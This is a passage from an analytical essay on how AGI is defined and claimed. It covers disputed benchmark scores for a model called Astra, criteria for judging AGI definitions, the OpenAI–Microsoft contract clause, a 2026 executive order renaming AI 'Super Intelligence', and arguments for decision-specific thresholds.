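Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased, more capable model produced the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society also considers this result, and warns against crediting one system with what several have done. Suppose system A scores 90 for mathematics and 20 for planning, and system B scores 20 and 90. Taking the better score for each ability gives a profile of 90 and 90, which passes a conjunctive rule at any mark up to 90, although each system alone fails at any mark above 20. "OpenAI has built AGI" and "Astra is AGI" are therefore different claims, and the first would still need a test of the systems working together.

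### How firm the scores are

Live Science reports that the draft announcement OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the published page gave 99.9%. Both numbers match ARC Prize's results for the same harness, one at "max" reasoning effort and the other at "high". OpenAI may simply have switched to the best of six settings. Picking the best setting inflates a score, but here the difference is only 1.3 points.

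The hallucination rate is more worrying. OpenAI cut its published figure from 4.2% to 2.0% after the launch and then changed it back. Reuel and Hardy attribute such shifts to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test with small changes to the prompts, the harness or the amount of compute until the score peaks. Artificial Analysis, using its own test, measured a hallucination rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both tests show a large improvement over Sol, but 4.2% and 51% can't measure the same thing. A grader deciding whether Astra earns the AGI score's four points for avoiding hallucinations would get opposite impressions from the two tests.

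At launch, Artificial Analysis also gave Astra 61 on its Intelligence Index, an average of several tests, the same score as Sol. Live Science says that these findings contradict OpenAI's, but both can be right. Astra improved a lot on some abilities and got worse on others, and these changes can cancel out in an average. A grader who gave enough weight to customer support and long documents could therefore rank Astra below its predecessor.

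### What a definition needs before it can settle a claim

More test results wouldn't have settled the September dispute unless the two sides had first agreed on what counts. Aguilera Briones proposes criteria for judging whether a definition of AGI can settle such a claim at all. He rates a definition as high, partial or low on five of them:

- Operationalizability: competent people could run a test and agree on the outcome. In his words, a definition "that cannot be failed cannot be passed".
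- Generality: the definition requires breadth, and nobody can choose the areas after seeing how a system performs.
- Explicitness on autonomy: it states whether a system must act on its own or may wait for prompts. Either answer is acceptable.
- Reference standard: it specifies which people, or what fixed level, the system has to match.
- Procedural stability: the rule keeps its meaning over time, with a public record of changes, and nobody alters it once the results are known.

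The sixth criterion is an unscored audit that records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise it. Aguilera Briones keeps the audit separate because an author's financial interest doesn't make a definition false.

He applies the five scored criteria to one example from each of five families of definition.

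| Family and example | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance ("better than people at most cognitive tasks") | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic (OpenAI's Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of capability (Morris and colleagues) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychometric (the AGI score) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
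| Learning efficiency (ARC-AGI) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

No family of definitions rates high on every criterion. The definition in the top row is the easiest for a system to satisfy and also the vaguest, which makes it the most convenient for someone who wants to announce AGI.

Some of the high ratings look generous. Aguilera Briones gives the AGI score full credit for a reproducible test because it borrows from standardised psychology, although hand scoring makes its results hard to reproduce. He also rates its reference standard as high, although its pass marks are set at several different human levels. He rates ARC-AGI's stability as partial because the second test was much harder than the first, so scores on the two aren't comparable. Another reason for a partial rating is that ARC Prize changed the third test's human baseline after publishing the first results. It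 explained the change publicly, but the new baseline made a near-perfect score like Astra's easier to reach.

A definition could also be rated high on all five criteria and still rest on tests that don't measure what their names suggest. Aguilera Briones accepts this, and says that a low rating means only that a definition is badly suited to settling public disputes.

Huang's sentence can't be assessed by these standards because it gives no test, range of tasks or comparison group, and leaves open whether a system that needs people to set its tasks would count. The audit would cover Nvidia's interest, since it sells the chips that AI companies depend on. Aguilera Briones sees interests on both sides for OpenAI, because announcing AGI can help a company raise money, while delaying the announcement can keep regulators away. We therefore can't infer from OpenAI's stake which way its judgement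 is likely to lean.

### A contract that depended on AGI

For years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest partner, attached financial consequences to the term "AGI." Aguilera Briones divides the public record into three phases.

| Period | Who decided whether AGI had arrived | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI, according to public reports | Commercial terms of the partnership |
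| October 2025 | OpenAI, with verification by an independent expert panel | Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and to offering its models through Azure |
| April 2026 | No longer central | Licence now non-exclusive; remaining payments no longer tied to technological milestones |

Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, so an independent panel might appeal to both. But if the definition of AGI is vague, the panel has to write the missing parts itself, and the losing side has reason to dispute them.

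Six months later the companies removed most of the terms that depended on the verdict. They haven't said why, or whether the panel still has a role. They may have found the trigger unworkable, or they may have wanted new terms for ordinary commercial reasons. Both companies were well advised and had a great deal at stake, and they redesigned the arrangement twice in seven years.

The change also makes the September remarks by Brockman, OpenAI's president, easier to understand. Saying "we're there" a year earlier would almost certainly have raised the question of whether OpenAI was about to end Microsoft's exclusive rights. By September 2026, the statement mattered much less under the contract.

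Microsoft and OpenAI could renegotiate because both were parties to the contract, but a government that writes someone else's threshold into its laws can't. If the company or institute that set the threshold revises it, the government has to accept the revision, reject it, or develop enough expertise to write its own.

### An official definition with no threshold

On 29 September, President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Croxton (2026) had noted a few days earlier in *'Super Intelligence'* that the phrase already had a technical meaning. Researchers use it for AI that is far more capable than people.

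Donald Trump's executive order gives "super intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law, according to the full text printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises that meaning as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect real or virtual environments. The definition doesn't refer to how well the system performs, so it includes a spam filter, which predicts which messages are junk and moves them to another folder.

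This definition is provisional. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition for Congress that reflects the capabilities described at the start of the order. That passage describes systems that "amplify human ingenuity and unlock new forms of creativity", which would be very hard to turn into a testable threshold. Kratsios also had to assess whether the new definition should change or replace the existing one.

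Replacing the definition could matter more than changing the name. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the order itself changes no statute and puts no obligations on companies. But if Congress adopted a new definition, it could change which products fall under each law that uses the old one. For example, a definition with a high capability threshold could remove ordinary software from laws that now cover it.

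The order doesn't require the White House to publish the proposal, and no proposal appears to have become public. After the November elections, the argument was still about the name. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), Trump said the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. A binding rule would probably need a formal process and could be challenged on free-speech grounds.

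Other politicians need a narrower definition. Six days before the order, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to prohibit superintelligence. The effect of such a ban would depend almost entirely on how it defined the term. Under the order's provisional wording, it would outlaw spam filters. Genewein and colleagues require a system to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks, and a ban with a definition that demanding might take effect only after the danger it was meant to prevent had already arisen.

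### The case against a single threshold

Toner thinks it is time to stop using the term AGI. She compares it to a cloud, which looks like a single object from far away but is spread over a wide area when you are inside it. Twenty years ago, every AI system was so far from meeting any definition of AGI that the differences between the definitions hardly mattered. If abilities had improved evenly since then, a system might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Because capability profiles are jagged, today's systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others, so two people can agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

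She recommends that people name the specific event they mean. Her examples include AI that fully automates AI research, is as adaptable as people, no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, or deserves moral consideration. A system could reach any of these without the others, and each raises different worries. This seems a clear improvement, although "as adaptable as people" needs a reference group and a test just as much as AGI does. She still considers "superintelligence" a useful term for systems far beyond today's, because they are still a long way off. One of her readers replied that misleading definitions of that word were already appearing, and the executive order gives good reason for this worry.

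Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object on different grounds. In Aguilera Briones's summary, they argue that definitions of intelligence reflect contested values about which capacities matter and which futures are worth building, so a single shared definition is neither available nor desirable. Better measurement wouldn't remove that disagreement. For example, whether we choose a definition that includes caring for people or one that covers only office work depends partly on what we respect.

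But some decisions have to be made before the disagreement ends. A court has to decide whether a condition in a contract has been met, a regulator has to decide whether a rule applies, and someone has to score a forecast as right or wrong. None of them can do this from an uneven profile of ten scores alone.

This reply is right that each decision needs a threshold, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. Suppose that acting as if a system is AGI when it isn't costs a, that failing to act when it is costs b, and that p is the probability that it is. Acting is better on average when the expected cost of a false alarm is lower than the expected cost of a miss:

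(1 − p) × a < p × b, which is the same as p > a / (a + b)

A safety regulator who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm should act once the probability that AGI has arrived exceeds 10%. A company that would lose nine times as much from a premature declaration as from a late one should wait until it exceeds 90%. At 40%, the regulator should act and the company should wait, even though they use the same definition and agree about the evidence. A single public announcement that AGI has or hasn't arrived would mislead at least one of them.

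A regulator and an employer would probably want different definitions, since the regulator worries about a system's strongest abilities and the employer about its weakest. Forecasters can use any definition, as long as they write it down before they start forecasting.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already use narrower thresholds for some safety decisions. These thresholds are much less vague, but they still raise the question of who decides. Aguilera Briones finds that OpenAI leaves the final decision to its own leadership, with advice from an internal safety group. Anthropic publishes risk reports and a record of changes, and says it hopes to add independent external review, but it still certifies its own results.
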